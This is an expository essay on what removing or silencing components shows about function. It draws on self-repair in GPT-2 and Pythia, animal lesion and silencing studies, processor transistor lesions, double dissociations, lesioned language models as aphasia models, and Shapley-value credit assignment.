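### Release and backup in one network

The two accounts disagree more about the word "dormant" than about the measurements. The backups in GPT-2 small contributed 0.57 to the margin before any ablation, and their response grew as researchers removed one, two and then three name movers. That fits a graded coupling better than a switch. The perfectly dormant backup in *Conditional Co-Ablation* is a mathematical extreme that shows what intact-model methods can miss. The scoring method works whether or not real heads resemble that extreme.

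If we treat removing the name movers as a dose of 0, the backups as a group fit Ahmad and colleagues' formula with $\text{own}=1.68$ and $\gamma=-1.11$. This is only an illustration, because two points always fit a line and the two papers measure contribution differently. So the backups could be counterweights to the name movers while supporting the correct name all along.

The methods would give different results for a pure counterweight, though. Suppose the effect of removing a unit is its contribution to the margin. For the backups, the squared effect grows from $0.57^2$ to $1.68^2$, so their conditional co-ablation score is about 2.5. For a pure counterweight with a gain of −1, the squared effect falls from 1 to 0, so its score is −1. Conditional co-ablation would rank it near the bottom, although its release also protects the output.

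Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured both kinds of repair in the same runs of the names task. They removed the heads that retrieve the correct name and split the loss as follows:

$$H=D-R-B-N$$

$D$ is the direct contribution of the removed heads, and $H$ is the loss that reaches the output. $R$ is the reduction in suppression by heads like the negative name movers. These heads attend to whichever name the retrieval heads have promoted and lower its score, so they lower it less when nothing has promoted it. $B$ is the net change in all the other heads and feed-forward blocks, and $N$ is the effect of normalisation.

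In GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, released suppression accounted for part of the self-repair, but the backup response accounted for more. Removing the ten strongest retrieval heads caused 0.97 points of repair, with 0.32 from released suppression and 0.51 from the backup response, leaving about 0.14 for normalisation. When the researchers removed twenty or more heads, the backup response was at least twice as large as the contribution from released suppression.

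Gupta and colleagues then compared six sizes of Pythia, a family of models trained on the same data in the same order. They removed retrieval heads with a similar total contribution from each model. In some runs they also held the responding heads at their intact outputs, to see how much would be lost without them. The table gives four of the six models:

| Model | Contribution removed | Loss in margin | Loss, backups held | Loss, backups and suppression heads held |
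|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.797 | −0.067 | 0.078 | 0.728 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.795 | −0.226 | −0.125 | 0.815 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.888 | 0.476 | 1.316 | 1.770 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.851 | 0.581 | 0.878 | 1.018 |

In the model with one billion parameters, removing heads that supplied 0.795 points of the margin increased the margin by 0.226 points. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that these heads were useless or slightly harmful. But when the other heads were held fixed, removing them reduced the margin by 0.815 points.

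The 12-billion-parameter model repairs much less. Its suppression heads apply only about 0.2 points of suppression in the intact model, compared with 1.1 in the smallest Pythia, so there is less suppression to release. It still has backups, since preventing their response adds about 0.3 points to the loss. But the response involves many more heads (34 make up 90% of the positive response, compared with one in the one-billion model), and Gupta and colleagues suggest that some of the changes may cancel out.

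So, at least on this task, a harmless removal in a small model is probably weaker evidence that the removed part is unimportant than it would be in a large model. Much of what researchers know about self-repair comes from GPT-2 small. Gupta and colleagues found a similar trend in a second model family, OPT, but did not test other abilities.

### Two hemispheres of the mouse

All the repair described so far happens within a single run of a network whose weights never change, so the network responds the same way each time the removal is repeated. A brain can also compensate immediately, but unlike a network with fixed weights, it can readjust over hours or days without practising the task, and it can relearn the task through practice. If a lesion looks harmless after a month, all three processes may have contributed to the recovery.

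Li and colleagues (2016) isolated the brain's immediate response to silencing in an experiment on mice. A mouse felt the position of a pole with its whiskers, waited, and then licked left or right for a drink. While it waited, neurons in the premotor cortex, which prepares movements, already signalled which way it would lick. Li and colleagues briefly silenced this area in one hemisphere. As Hu and colleagues describe, this disturbed the activity there, but the normal pattern returned soon after the silencing ended. When Li and colleagues silenced the area in both hemispheres, the pattern did not return before the mouse had to respond. Evidently, when only one hemisphere was silenced, the other had kept the plan and helped restore it.

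The mouse's two hemispheres exchange signals, so the silenced area itself can recover the information once the silencing stops. Self-repair in a transformer differs because a removed head stays removed throughout the run, and later components can only compensate for its absence.

Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, repeated the one-sided silencing in a larger group of mice while recording from both hemispheres. On average, the mice still licked the correct way in 77.3% of trials, compared with 83.9% without silencing, but individual mice differed greatly. In many, each hemisphere kept the plan while the other was silenced. In others, silencing the left hemisphere also destroyed the plan in the right, and neither recovered it in time, though silencing the right had little effect on the left.

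Both hemispheres normally carried the plan in all these mice, and their signals almost always agreed. A probe would have found two copies of the information even in the animals where one copy depended on the other. The second copy protected the behaviour only when damage to the first did not spread to it.

The arrangement also depended on the task. In the standard version, the pole touched the whiskers on the right, which send their signals to the left hemisphere. When Chen and colleagues trained other mice with the pole on the left, the right hemisphere drove the left instead.

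When some neurons are silenced, the immediate response of others does not always preserve behaviour. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes an experiment in which researchers marked neurons in the hippocampus that had been active while mice were in a place associated with cocaine. Silencing these neurons caused other, previously quiet neurons to become active. The mice then lost their preference for the place, so the new activity did not serve the same function as the old.

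The same review describes a case in which a small removal did harm although a larger one did not. Animals could still retrieve memories when researchers silenced the dentate gyrus with light. But silencing only the 6% to 9% of its cells that had been active during learning impaired retrieval, while silencing a similar number of other active cells did not. The strong form, applied to the first result, would have ruled out the cells active during learning, even though the second result suggests that retrieval depends on them.

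### Silenced birds and lesioned birds

Slower recovery is harder to study because an animal usually practises while it recovers. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) dealt with this in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* by choosing learned skills that the animals would not perform by accident.

Researchers trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. When they injected the motor cortex with a drug that silences neurons, the rats performed badly. But rats with permanent damage to a much larger part of the same area could still perform the skill when first tested five to ten days later. In one rat that went through both procedures, the drug severely disrupted lever pressing, but the later lesion had no visible effect after ten days.

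The researchers then studied zebra finches, whose song circuits are better understood. An area called Nif sends signals to HVC, which is thought to control the timing of the song. Silencing Nif with the drug reduced adult birds' songs to something like the babbling of young birds, or of birds that have lost HVC. Injecting the drug slightly above Nif, closer to HVC, had no such effect, so leakage into HVC was an unlikely explanation. Other birds received permanent lesions of Nif on both sides. They did not sing on the first day, but they resumed on the second with songs that were close to normal.

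Those birds had no chance to relearn the song by singing, so something else must have restored it. To find out what, Otchy and colleagues recorded from HVC while they destroyed Nif on one side of the brain. The lesion removed more than 80% of Nif in only four of eleven birds, and most of the analysis relies on those four. Their HVC activity dropped immediately, then recovered over several hours. Some of their first songs were badly degraded, but by the second day the songs were reliably back to normal. The pattern of HVC activity during singing also returned, mostly overnight.

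Otchy and colleagues suggest that neurons in HVC became easier to excite after losing their usual input, which returned their activity to its normal level. They tested this in a simulated chain of neurons. Removing the input made the chain run slowly and often stop early, and small adjustments to each neuron restored the chain. The birds' songs also slowed down and broke off early before they recovered. This similarity supports the explanation, although the researchers do not rule out others.

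Nif is necessary for adult song on the day of the damage but not two days later. The definition of necessity therefore has to specify when the test is done, as well as the task, the replacement value and the other conditions. Otchy and colleagues conclude that Nif is permissive for adult song, meaning that HVC needs Nif's input to keep working normally, but the song does not depend on information that only Nif can supply. Testing two days after a lesion gives good evidence for the second claim but would not reveal the first.

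Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of optical silencing, was not surprised that temporary and permanent damage had different effects. He told Reardon (*Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, 2015) that any manipulation may give only a partial account, because the brain works on several time scales.

### Recovery with practice

Most recoveries are harder to classify than the finches'. Sato and colleagues (2019), in *Interhemispherically dynamic representation of an eye movement-related activity in mouse frontal cortex*, silenced the same area of one hemisphere on successive days. On the first day, the mice had great difficulty moving their eyes towards the opposite side. On later days the same silencing had little effect, and more neurons in the other hemisphere now signalled the affected movement. When the researchers silenced that hemisphere too, the difficulty returned.

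The last step identifies what took over, which a single lesion could not do. We can't tell from this whether the mice needed practice to recover, because animals use their eyes all the time. Otchy and colleagues avoided testing basic movements for the same reason. But the experiment does rule out one common explanation of recovery, since light can silence neurons without the inflammation and scarring that follow a lesion.

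Monkeys seem to have a similar reserve for rapid eye movements. *Methods matter*, a guide to lesion methods, explains that the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus each have their own connection to the circuits that move the eyes. Permanently destroying either area alone causes only temporary difficulty, but destroying both causes lasting difficulty. A researcher who waited for recovery and then applied the strong form to each area separately would conclude that neither is necessary.

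A behaviour can recover even if its circuit does not return to its old state. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently silenced many of the neurons that inhibit their neighbours in songbirds' HVC. The birds' songs were severely disrupted for 30 to 90 days, then became very similar to the originals. But individual HVC neurons still fired less than normal while the birds rested in the dark. A test that scored only the song would not have detected this difference.

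## When removal breaks the system: what the failure shows

A radio may howl when a part is missing, but nobody who repairs radios would conclude that the part was a howl suppressor. In *Gadgets and understanding the brain*, an interview recorded in 2006, the psychologist Richard Gregory complained that many neurologists draw this kind of conclusion when a patient loses some brain tissue and gains a symptom. He said that removing a part leaves a different system, in which each remaining part works differently.

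Suppose some sound leaks from a radio's loudspeaker back to its input, and each trip round this loop multiplies the leak by 0.8. After ten trips only about a tenth of it is left, so nobody hears it. The loop includes a filter that picks out the station and also happens to halve the signal. Without the filter, each trip multiplies the leak by 1.6, so after ten trips it is about 110 times as strong as at the start, and the radio howls. The amplifier and loudspeaker produce the howl, though neither has changed.

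The weak form of the removal criterion gives the right answer here. Removing the filter breaks the radio, so the radio depends on the filter. But the failure doesn't show what the filter does, which is usually what the person who removed it wanted to know.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran removal tests on a machine that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, and built a simulation accurate enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the processor would still start each game.

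Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on any of the games, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three. At most 385 others stopped one or two games, and some of these stopped only one. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might call a transistor that stops only Donkey Kong "the Donkey Kong transistor".

Jonas and Kording call this kind of finding "grossly misleading" because no transistor on the chip is specialised for a game. Transistors make up simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use. Whether a game needs a particular transistor depends on which operations the game performs.

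A simplified adder shows how removing one transistor can stop one game but not the others. In binary, 9 + 8 is 1001 + 1000. Adding the two leftmost digits produces a carry into a fifth column, which gives 10001, or 17. Suppose one transistor passes on that carry. If that transistor is removed, the chip gets 00001, or 1. The sum 3 + 4 needs no carry there and still comes out as 7. If Donkey Kong adds 9 and 8 while starting up, and the other two games never need this carry, only Donkey Kong stops.

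The experiment should have been easier than lesioning a brain, because the chip has only one type of transistor, always responds the same way, and cannot reorganise itself after damage. Part of the problem was that each game uses many of the chip's operations at once. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation at every step. Neuroscientists can rarely isolate one operation like this, since even simple animal behaviour involves attention, perception and movement.

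In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, Brown (2014) imagines a neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. She picks out the few that have trouble only with their video output, finds that the damage overlaps on the video card, and correctly concludes that the card is necessary for video. That would be enough for a technician who wanted to know which part to replace, but not for someone who wanted to build a video card.

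### Relevance and role

Hu and colleagues distinguish a component's causal relevance from its causal role, which people tend to conflate when interpreting removal tests. A component is causally relevant to a behaviour if changing it changes the behaviour. Its causal role is the operation it performs. For example, the brain area Nif was causally relevant to the zebra finches' song, but its role was only to keep the next area working normally.

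Hu and colleagues advise researchers to identify a role by first stating the proposed operation and then working out what else it predicts. The predictions should cover where and when an intervention should have an effect, which later quantities should change and how, and which should stay the same.

The transistor is a good place to try this. Suppose Donkey Kong adds 9 and 8, and also 6 and 6, which needs a carry out of the third column. Here are three accounts of the transistor's role and what each predicts after its removal:

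| Test after removal | It passes the fourth column's carry | It passes the third column's carry | It works for Donkey Kong alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donkey Kong | stops | stops | stops |
| 3 + 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 9 + 8 | 1 | 17 | 17 |
| 6 + 6 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| A new game that depends on 9 + 8 | stops | runs | runs |

Every account predicts that Donkey Kong will stop running when the transistor is removed, but they predict different sums from the broken adder, so checking the sums can help decide between them. Another useful test is to correct the adder's output. If the transistor's only role is to pass the fourth column's carry, then writing 17 into the chip's memory wherever the broken adder has written 1 instead of 17 should get Donkey Kong running again.

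Lakretz and colleagues found that removing unit 776 from their network harmed its performance on hard sentences with plural subjects, while removing unit 988 harmed its performance on those with singular subjects. The two results together are more informative than either alone. They suggest that neither unit merely kept the network's memory working, since removing such a unit should have harmed performance on both kinds of sentence.

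### Single and double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have relied on such patterns for a long time. A dissociation is the loss of one ability with another spared. Here are invented percentages for a healthy person and two patients with damage to different parts of the brain:

| | Reading | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy person | 95 | 95 |
| Patient 1 | 40 | 95 |
| Patient 2 | 95 | 40 |

Patient 1's results alone are a single dissociation. They rule out some explanations, such as a general inability to follow instructions, but they don't show that reading and arithmetic depend on different things. Reading may be the harder test. Suppose both abilities draw on one resource, and a person needs 70 units of it to read well but only 40 to do arithmetic well. A patient left with 50 units will read badly and calculate normally.

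Adding Patient 2 makes a double dissociation, a term that Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced in 1955. Any amount of the resource that is enough for reading is also enough for arithmetic, so the explanation that worked for Patient 1 can't account for both patients. The argument doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the amounts of the resource that the patients have left, and suppose more of it never lowers either score. Patient 1 reads worse than Patient 2, so $r_1<r_2$. But Patient 2 is worse at arithmetic, so $r_2<r_1$, which is a contradiction. Tim Shallice trusted double dissociations more than single ones because they exclude this kind of explanation.

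Many researchers infer from a double dissociation between reading and arithmetic that the brain has a separate component for each. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* states the usual conclusion more cautiously, as a "relative functional independence" of the two damaged areas. Its example is that damage to Broca's area causes a loss of speech, while damage to Wernicke's area causes a loss of comprehension. Critics have objected that the inference presupposes a mind made of modules. On the philosopher Jerry Fodor's demanding definition, modules are innate, specialised subsystems that work independently of the rest of the mind. A double dissociation is far too little evidence for modules of that kind. It is harder to say whether it is evidence for any division between the two abilities.

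### Double dissociation without separate modules

Some patients with reading disorders do much better with concrete words, such as "table", than with abstract ones, such as "truth". At least one patient, known as CAV, showed the opposite pattern, reading 55% of abstract words but doing worse on concrete ones. Researchers usually infer from such opposite patterns that the brain handles the two kinds of word separately.

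Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation without Modularity*, produced both patterns in an artificial network that had no separate modules for concrete and abstract words. *Commentary on Thomas* explains how. The network learned to map a word's spelling to its meaning. Feed-forward connections carried information from the spelling towards the meaning, and recurrent connections, which form loops, then helped complete the meaning. The meanings of concrete words had more features, so these words made better use of the recurrent connections and depended less on the feed-forward ones. Damage to the feed-forward connections was therefore worse for abstract words, and damage to the recurrent connections was worse for concrete words.

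Suppose the network reads a word correctly if the word gets at least 6 points of support. An abstract word gets 6 points from the feed-forward connections and 2 from the recurrent ones, while a concrete word gets 2 from the feed-forward connections and 6 from the recurrent ones.

| Damage | Abstract word | Concrete word |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 + 2 = 8, correct | 2 + 6 = 8, correct |
| Feed-forward support halved | 3 + 2 = 5, wrong | 1 + 6 = 7, correct |
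| Recurrent support halved | 6 + 1 = 7, correct | 2 + 3 = 5, wrong |

In Plaut's network, both sets of connections process both concrete and abstract words, so a double dissociation doesn't always mean that each ability has its own module. A researcher could still correctly infer from the dissociation that the network has two sets of connections that can be damaged separately and make different contributions. It would be wrong to label one set "concrete words" and the other "abstract words".

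However, random damage within either set could sometimes produce either deficit, so even the location of the damage did not reliably predict the symptom. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* extends this to a network with a single route and a single mechanism. Random damage to such a network usually harms two abilities about equally, but occasionally harms one much more than the other. The paper argues that apparent double dissociations are just the two tails of the bell curve formed by these differences.

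Suppose the difference between two test scores follows a bell curve across damaged copies of a network, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 10 points. Among 1,000 copies, about 23 will score at least 20 points lower on the first test than on the second, and about 23 will show the reverse. A researcher who published one striking case of each kind would have a double dissociation. Brown's neuropsychologist ran the same risk by choosing a few computers out of a hundred because their faults were specific. Researchers who study networks can easily avoid this risk by repeating the damage hundreds of times and publishing the whole distribution.

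### What logic allows

The proof that one resource could not explain both patients assumed that more of the resource never lowers a score. Suppose that reading and arithmetic both depend on how excitable one set of neurons is, on a scale from 0 to 10. The healthy person is at 5, Patient 1 is at 9, and Patient 2 is at 1. If reading suffers when the level is well above 5 and arithmetic suffers when it is well below 5, this one quantity can produce every score in the table.

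Dunn and Kirsner proposed a stricter test in 1988 and returned to the problem in *What can we infer from double dissociations?* (2003). The test is to find a reversed association, in which two scores rise together between some cases and move in opposite directions between others. A third patient who scored 60 on both tests would create one here. Excitability can't explain this patient, whose reading score would require a level above the healthy one and whose arithmetic score would require a level below it. No other single quantity would work either, as long as each score only rises, or only falls, as that quantity increases.

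The psychologists Kadlec and van Rooij accept that a reversed association is enough to infer at least two processes. This is a gain in rigour, but the conclusion can tell us very little. The two processes might be excitability and general alertness, in which case neither reading nor arithmetic would have a component of its own.

Two abilities can dissociate even when they share nearly all their parts. A television can lose its sound and keep its picture, or the reverse, although both depend on the same plug, power supply and tuner. The dissociation shows that each ability needs something the other doesn't, but this may be a part as minor as a loudspeaker cable. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes systematic damage to a simple electrical system and concludes that even in a modular system, double dissociations typically will not reveal the modules.

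These objections rule out double dissociation as a rule of proof, but they weaken it much less as evidence to be weighed against other explanations. If someone proposes excitability as the explanation, a researcher can measure it. Chater denies that double dissociation can reliably uncover cognitive structure in general, but he still thinks particular cases can be informative. In his example, which is only a single dissociation, some people with brain damage can read most whole words but have trouble with made-up ones. Whether or not the brain has modules, this counts against certain network models of reading, because they predict something else.

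### Damaged networks as models of patients

Plaut's network was based on one that Hinton and Shallice lesioned in 1991 to explain deep dyslexia, in which a person may read "forest" as "tree". These patients also make visual errors, mistaking a word for one that looks similar. A natural explanation is that they have two injuries, one to letter recognition and one to the store of meanings.

Hinton and Shallice trained a network to map spellings to meanings, representing similar meanings with similar patterns. Recurrent connections pulled an approximately correct pattern towards the nearest meaning the network had learned. Damage could shift the starting pattern slightly, so that it was pulled to a neighbouring meaning and "forest" became "tree". Damage in different places produced mixtures of visual errors and errors of meaning. So an error of meaning doesn't show that the damage was in the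 part of the network that represents meaning, and one injury may explain both kinds of error.

This modest use of a lesioned network shows that a certain kind of damage could produce a certain set of symptoms, which is enough to refute the claim that only two injuries could. It does not show whether the patient's brain works in the same way.

Researchers have recently tried the same thing with large language models. *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025) used a mixture-of-experts model, which passes each token through only a few of many interchangeable blocks, called experts. It reports that disabling selected experts imitated both Broca's aphasia, in which speech is halting, and Wernicke's aphasia, in which speech is fluent but makes little sense. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) compared lesions targeted at a particular type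 of aphasia with random lesions of the same size. The targeted lesions produced a more systematic, aphasia-like decline in both ordinary transformers and mixture-of-experts models.

Another test is to compare a damaged model with individual patients. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) compared how a damaged image-processing model and a large group of stroke survivors named pictures. Some lesions reproduced a patient's complete error profile without being tuned to that patient. The main exception was words that sound like the right one, such as "mat" for "cat", which the model produced much less often than the patients who were prone to them. If random lesions of the same size matched the patients equally well, the matches would show only that damage of about that size can produce such errors, not that the damaged units correspond to whatever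 the patient lost.

But a random control can be too weak a test. Roll and colleagues zeroed all the "key" weights, which help attention heads decide which earlier words to draw on, in the first half of a billion-parameter model. The average length of its answers fell from 27.4 to 2.9. Zeroing the same number of weights at random left it at 27.3. Zeroing a different type of weight, in the feed-forward blocks, gave an average length of 1.0, compared with 36.3 for random removal. The control shows that zeroing just any 3.8 million weights wouldn't have done the same damage. It doesn't show that the key weights have anything to do with language specifically, because a model that has stopped working altogether will also give very short answers.

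### Looking for the language units

If a model loses language when a part is removed, that alone doesn't show the part is for language. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) used a method from brain imaging to find units that respond differently to sentences and to lists of made-up words. Removing these units damaged language abilities more than removing the same number of other units.

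*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) argues that setting units to zero can do harm unrelated to their importance, and that the selected units may include outliers. Zeroing a few massive activations, as described earlier, can ruin a model's performance on everything. The paper also objects that researchers doing this kind of work don't always check whether other abilities survive.

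The choice of replacement mattered in the study of grammar by Kryvosheieva and colleagues. Replacing the selected units with zeros lowered accuracy by about 6 points more than doing the same to random units. With an average value from grammatical sentences instead, removing the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.88% and removing random units lowered it by 5.82%, which shrank the gap to about 2 points. For five of the seven models, the two replacements gave almost identical results because the units' average activations were already close to zero. The results agreed least in GPT-2, where the average activations were often further from zero.

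*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) identified 5,228 neurons associated with grammatical categories, about 1.1% of the model's total. Disabling them changed the grammatical category of the predicted next word in 41.2% of cases, compared with 3.6% for random neurons. This is strong evidence that the neurons affect which kind of word the model predicts, but weaker evidence that the model lost its grammar, because a change of category isn't always a mistake. For instance, either a noun like "dog" or an adjective like "old" can follow "the".

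Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, ran the most thorough test of selectivity. They tested six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. In humans, each domain has its own brain network, although many of these tasks have not been tested in a brain scanner.

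Each problem came in two versions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For every neuron in the feed-forward blocks, the researchers estimated how much the answer would change if they replaced the neuron's activation with its value on the other version. They took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task, actually made the replacement while the model worked on another task, and did this for all 2,070 pairs of tasks. The results by domain were:

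| Neurons removed | Loss of accuracy, other tasks in the same domain | Loss of accuracy, tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Each domain's neurons act as a control for the others, and they are a better control than random neurons because every set is important for something. A general collapse would have shown up in the last column. The errors also fit selective damage. Models without their language neurons mostly reasoned correctly but made grammatical mistakes, while models without their physical-reasoning neurons drew wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences.

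The two versions of a sum have the same grammar, so a neuron that tracks grammar will have almost the same activation on both. Swapping one activation for the other will then have little effect on the model's answer, even if the model needs the neuron to read the question. Han and colleagues got similar results with zeros and averages, which largely resolves this concern. A smaller concern is that their selection method leaves out any neuron that does the same work on both versions of every problem, so the four domains could share many neurons that don't appear in the table. The results are good evidence that each domain has some neurons of its own, but they don't show how much of the model the domains share.

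Tasks in one domain also tend to use similar words, so the neurons might be responding to vocabulary. Han and colleagues found that GPT-2, an older model that can represent such words but failed the reasoning tasks, separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from each other. This counts against a pure vocabulary effect. Arithmetic allows a more direct check because a researcher can write the same calculation in numerals or in words, which is part of the reason *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) uses it.

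Combining the differences in a table like this into one number can make a single dissociation look like a double one. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) describes removing Chinese-selective and English-selective neurons from 17 models. Removing the Chinese-selective neurons hurt Chinese more than English in every model, but removing the English-selective neurons did not reliably hurt English more than Chinese. Yet the sum of the two differences was significantly positive in all 17. Suppose removing the Chinese neurons raises the error by 0.5 more for Chinese than for English, and removing the English neurons raises it by 0.1 less for English than for Chinese. The sum is a positive 0.4, even though there is only a single dissociation. The imbalance between the two languages also flipped when the researchers chose neurons by how strongly they fired instead of by their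 estimated effect on the error.

### Undoing a lesion

If a lesion causes a symptom by a particular route, blocking that route should remove the symptom. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to nine aphasia-like lesions in GPT-2 XL and the Pythia models. Deleting the direction in activation space associated with each lesion undid all nine, and the average probability of the output the lesions were chosen to produce fell to 0.001.

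The random controls weaken the evidence that the lesions worked through those directions. The researchers tried deleting three random directions for each lesion. At least one of them undid the lesion in eight of nine cases, and all three did in six, although they left the average probability higher, at 0.244. Deleting directions also damaged the language of intact models, so it may have suppressed the lesions' effects through general damage.

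Restoring normal speech is a harder test than removing a symptom. In a larger set of lesions, the researchers added a direction to the activations instead of deleting it. The lesion's own direction restored normal speech almost twice as often as a random one, but it worked in fewer than one attempt in ten.

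## Removing parts in combination

In cats, destroying one brain area may disrupt a behaviour, and destroying a second area as well may partly or completely restore it. Neuroscientists call this the Sprague effect. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) points out that anyone who saw only the first lesion would think they had good evidence that the behaviour needs the first area. Even the results of removing every part singly can't predict the recovery, because the recovery depends on how two parts interact.

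### Interactions

The interaction of two components is the effect of removing both, minus the sum of the effects of removing each alone. If $e(S)$ is the drop in score after removing the set $S$, then

$$I(B,C)=e(\{B,C\})-e(\{B\})-e(\{C\})$$

For the lamp with two batteries, the interaction of the batteries is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, because the light goes out only when both are removed. A positive interaction means that removing both parts does more damage than the sum of the separate losses. If a switch is wired in series with the lamp, removing the lamp, the switch or both causes the same loss of 1, so their interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The Sprague effect also gives −1 (0 − 1 − 0) if the second lesion is harmless alone and fully restores the behaviour, so the sign of an interaction does not identify its cause.

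*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) measured interactions between heads in GPT-2 small on the names task. One backup head had an effect of 0.05 on the margin in the intact model and 0.31 with the name movers removed, an interaction of 0.26. The heads that detect the repeated name work in series with the heads that use this information, like the lamp and the switch, and all 36 pairs had negative interactions.

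Comparing removal with insertion can show, with less computation, that a head interacts with other parts of the model. Removing one of the name movers lowered the margin by only 0.294, but inserting the same head's normal output while the model ran on a contrasting prompt raised the margin by 2.575. These numbers would be equal if the head's effect did not depend on the rest of the model. Insertion can also miss heads that matter. Inserting the outputs of the heads that detect repetition had almost no effect, because the contrasting prompts contained no repeated name for later heads to handle.

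More single replacements would not settle how two components combine. Suppose component A feeds component B, which copies it, and both are at 1 in the intact network. One researcher thinks the output is $a+b$. Another thinks it is

$$a+b+5(a-1)(b-a)$$

Changing A changes B to match, so $b-a$ stays at 0, and changing B alone leaves $a-1$ at 0. The extra term is therefore 0 whenever only one part is replaced, and the two formulas agree. To tell them apart, a researcher has to set A to 0 while holding B at 1, where the first formula gives 1 and the second gives −4.

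Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, calculated how much single replacements can miss in an idealised network whose components affect one another linearly. If the candidate explanations are polynomials of degree three or less, an explanation involving two components has 10 coefficients, and single replacements can determine 7 of them. With five components, they can determine only 16 of 56.

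An overlooked interaction between parts matters only if it is large. When Kadu and colleagues changed a head that feeds a name mover in GPT-2 small, the name mover's effect changed by only 2.62% of its usual size in the median run. The measurement on one head held up well when the other was changed, but it took a joint test to show this.

Removing parts in pairs can also miss a dependence. If a lamp has three batteries and needs only one, removing any one or two of them does nothing, so every pair has an interaction of 0. The dependence appears only when all three are removed. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, because a system with $n$ components has $2^n$ possible sets to remove. A researcher could test all 10,296 pairs of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, but not all of the roughly $2\times10^{43}$ sets.

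Researchers test a sample of combinations and try to predict the effects of removing the others. In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) did this in a synthetic network with a known structure. Increasing the number of tested pairs from 4 to 56 cut the average error in predicting untested removals from 0.0335 to 0.0148. The method found redundant parts well but did not reliably find parts that achieve more together than separately.

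### Sharing the credit

The Shapley value gives each component one number that takes every combination into account. Imagine assembling the system one part at a time, in a random order, and recording how much the score changes as each part goes in. A component's Shapley value is the average of its changes over all possible orders:

$$\varphi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\big[v(P_i^R\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^R)\big]$$

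Here $R$ is an order, $P_i^R$ is the set of components that go in before $i$, and $v(S)$ is the score when only the components in $S$ are working. For the lamp there are six orders:

| Order | Part that turns the light on |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

Adding A turns the light on in four of the six orders, and adding each battery does so in one. The Shapley values are therefore 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for the batteries, B and C, which scored 0 when removed one at a time. The values add up to 1, the score of the working lamp. Interchangeable parts always get equal values, and a part that never makes a difference gets 0.

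Because $v$ depends only on whether the lamp lights, the Shapley values are the same whether both batteries supply current or C is on standby. B's value of 1/6 therefore does not mean that B supplies a sixth of the current, or that the lamp would lose a sixth of its brightness without it. The values also do not show how the parts work together. Three separate bulbs that give 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 of the light in a room have the same Shapley values as the lamp and its batteries, even though the bulbs do not interact and removing one reduces the light by exactly that bulb's share.

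### A network that plays Space Invaders

Fakhar and Hilgetag compared single and multiple removals in a network of 19 neurons and 51 connections that had evolved, through simulated mutation and selection, to play the arcade game Space Invaders. The network scored 337 on average, against 148 for random play. They removed every neuron and every connection one at a time. They could not test all the combinations, since the 51 connections alone form more than two quadrillion sets, so they estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders, which came to about 70,000 combinations.

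In the single-removal tests, removing neuron 0 with all 11 of its connections hardly affected the score. Puzzlingly, cutting just one of those connections, the one from neuron 0 to itself, did more damage than cutting any other connection in the network.

Neuron 0 represented the action "do nothing". Input from neuron −4 raised its activity, and a connection to itself held it down. Without the self-connection, neuron 0 overpowered the other actions and the player stopped responding. Cutting the input as well kept neuron 0 quiet and the score recovered, a Sprague effect in a network that cannot learn or reorganise. Removing the whole neuron did no harm because it removed both connections at once.

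A simplified version shows how the two methods rate these connections. In this version, the network scores 0 if the input is present and the self-connection is missing, and 1 otherwise.

| | Self-connection | Input from −4 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing it alone | 1 | 0 |
| Change when it goes in first | 0 | −1 |
| Change when it goes in second | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | −1/2 |

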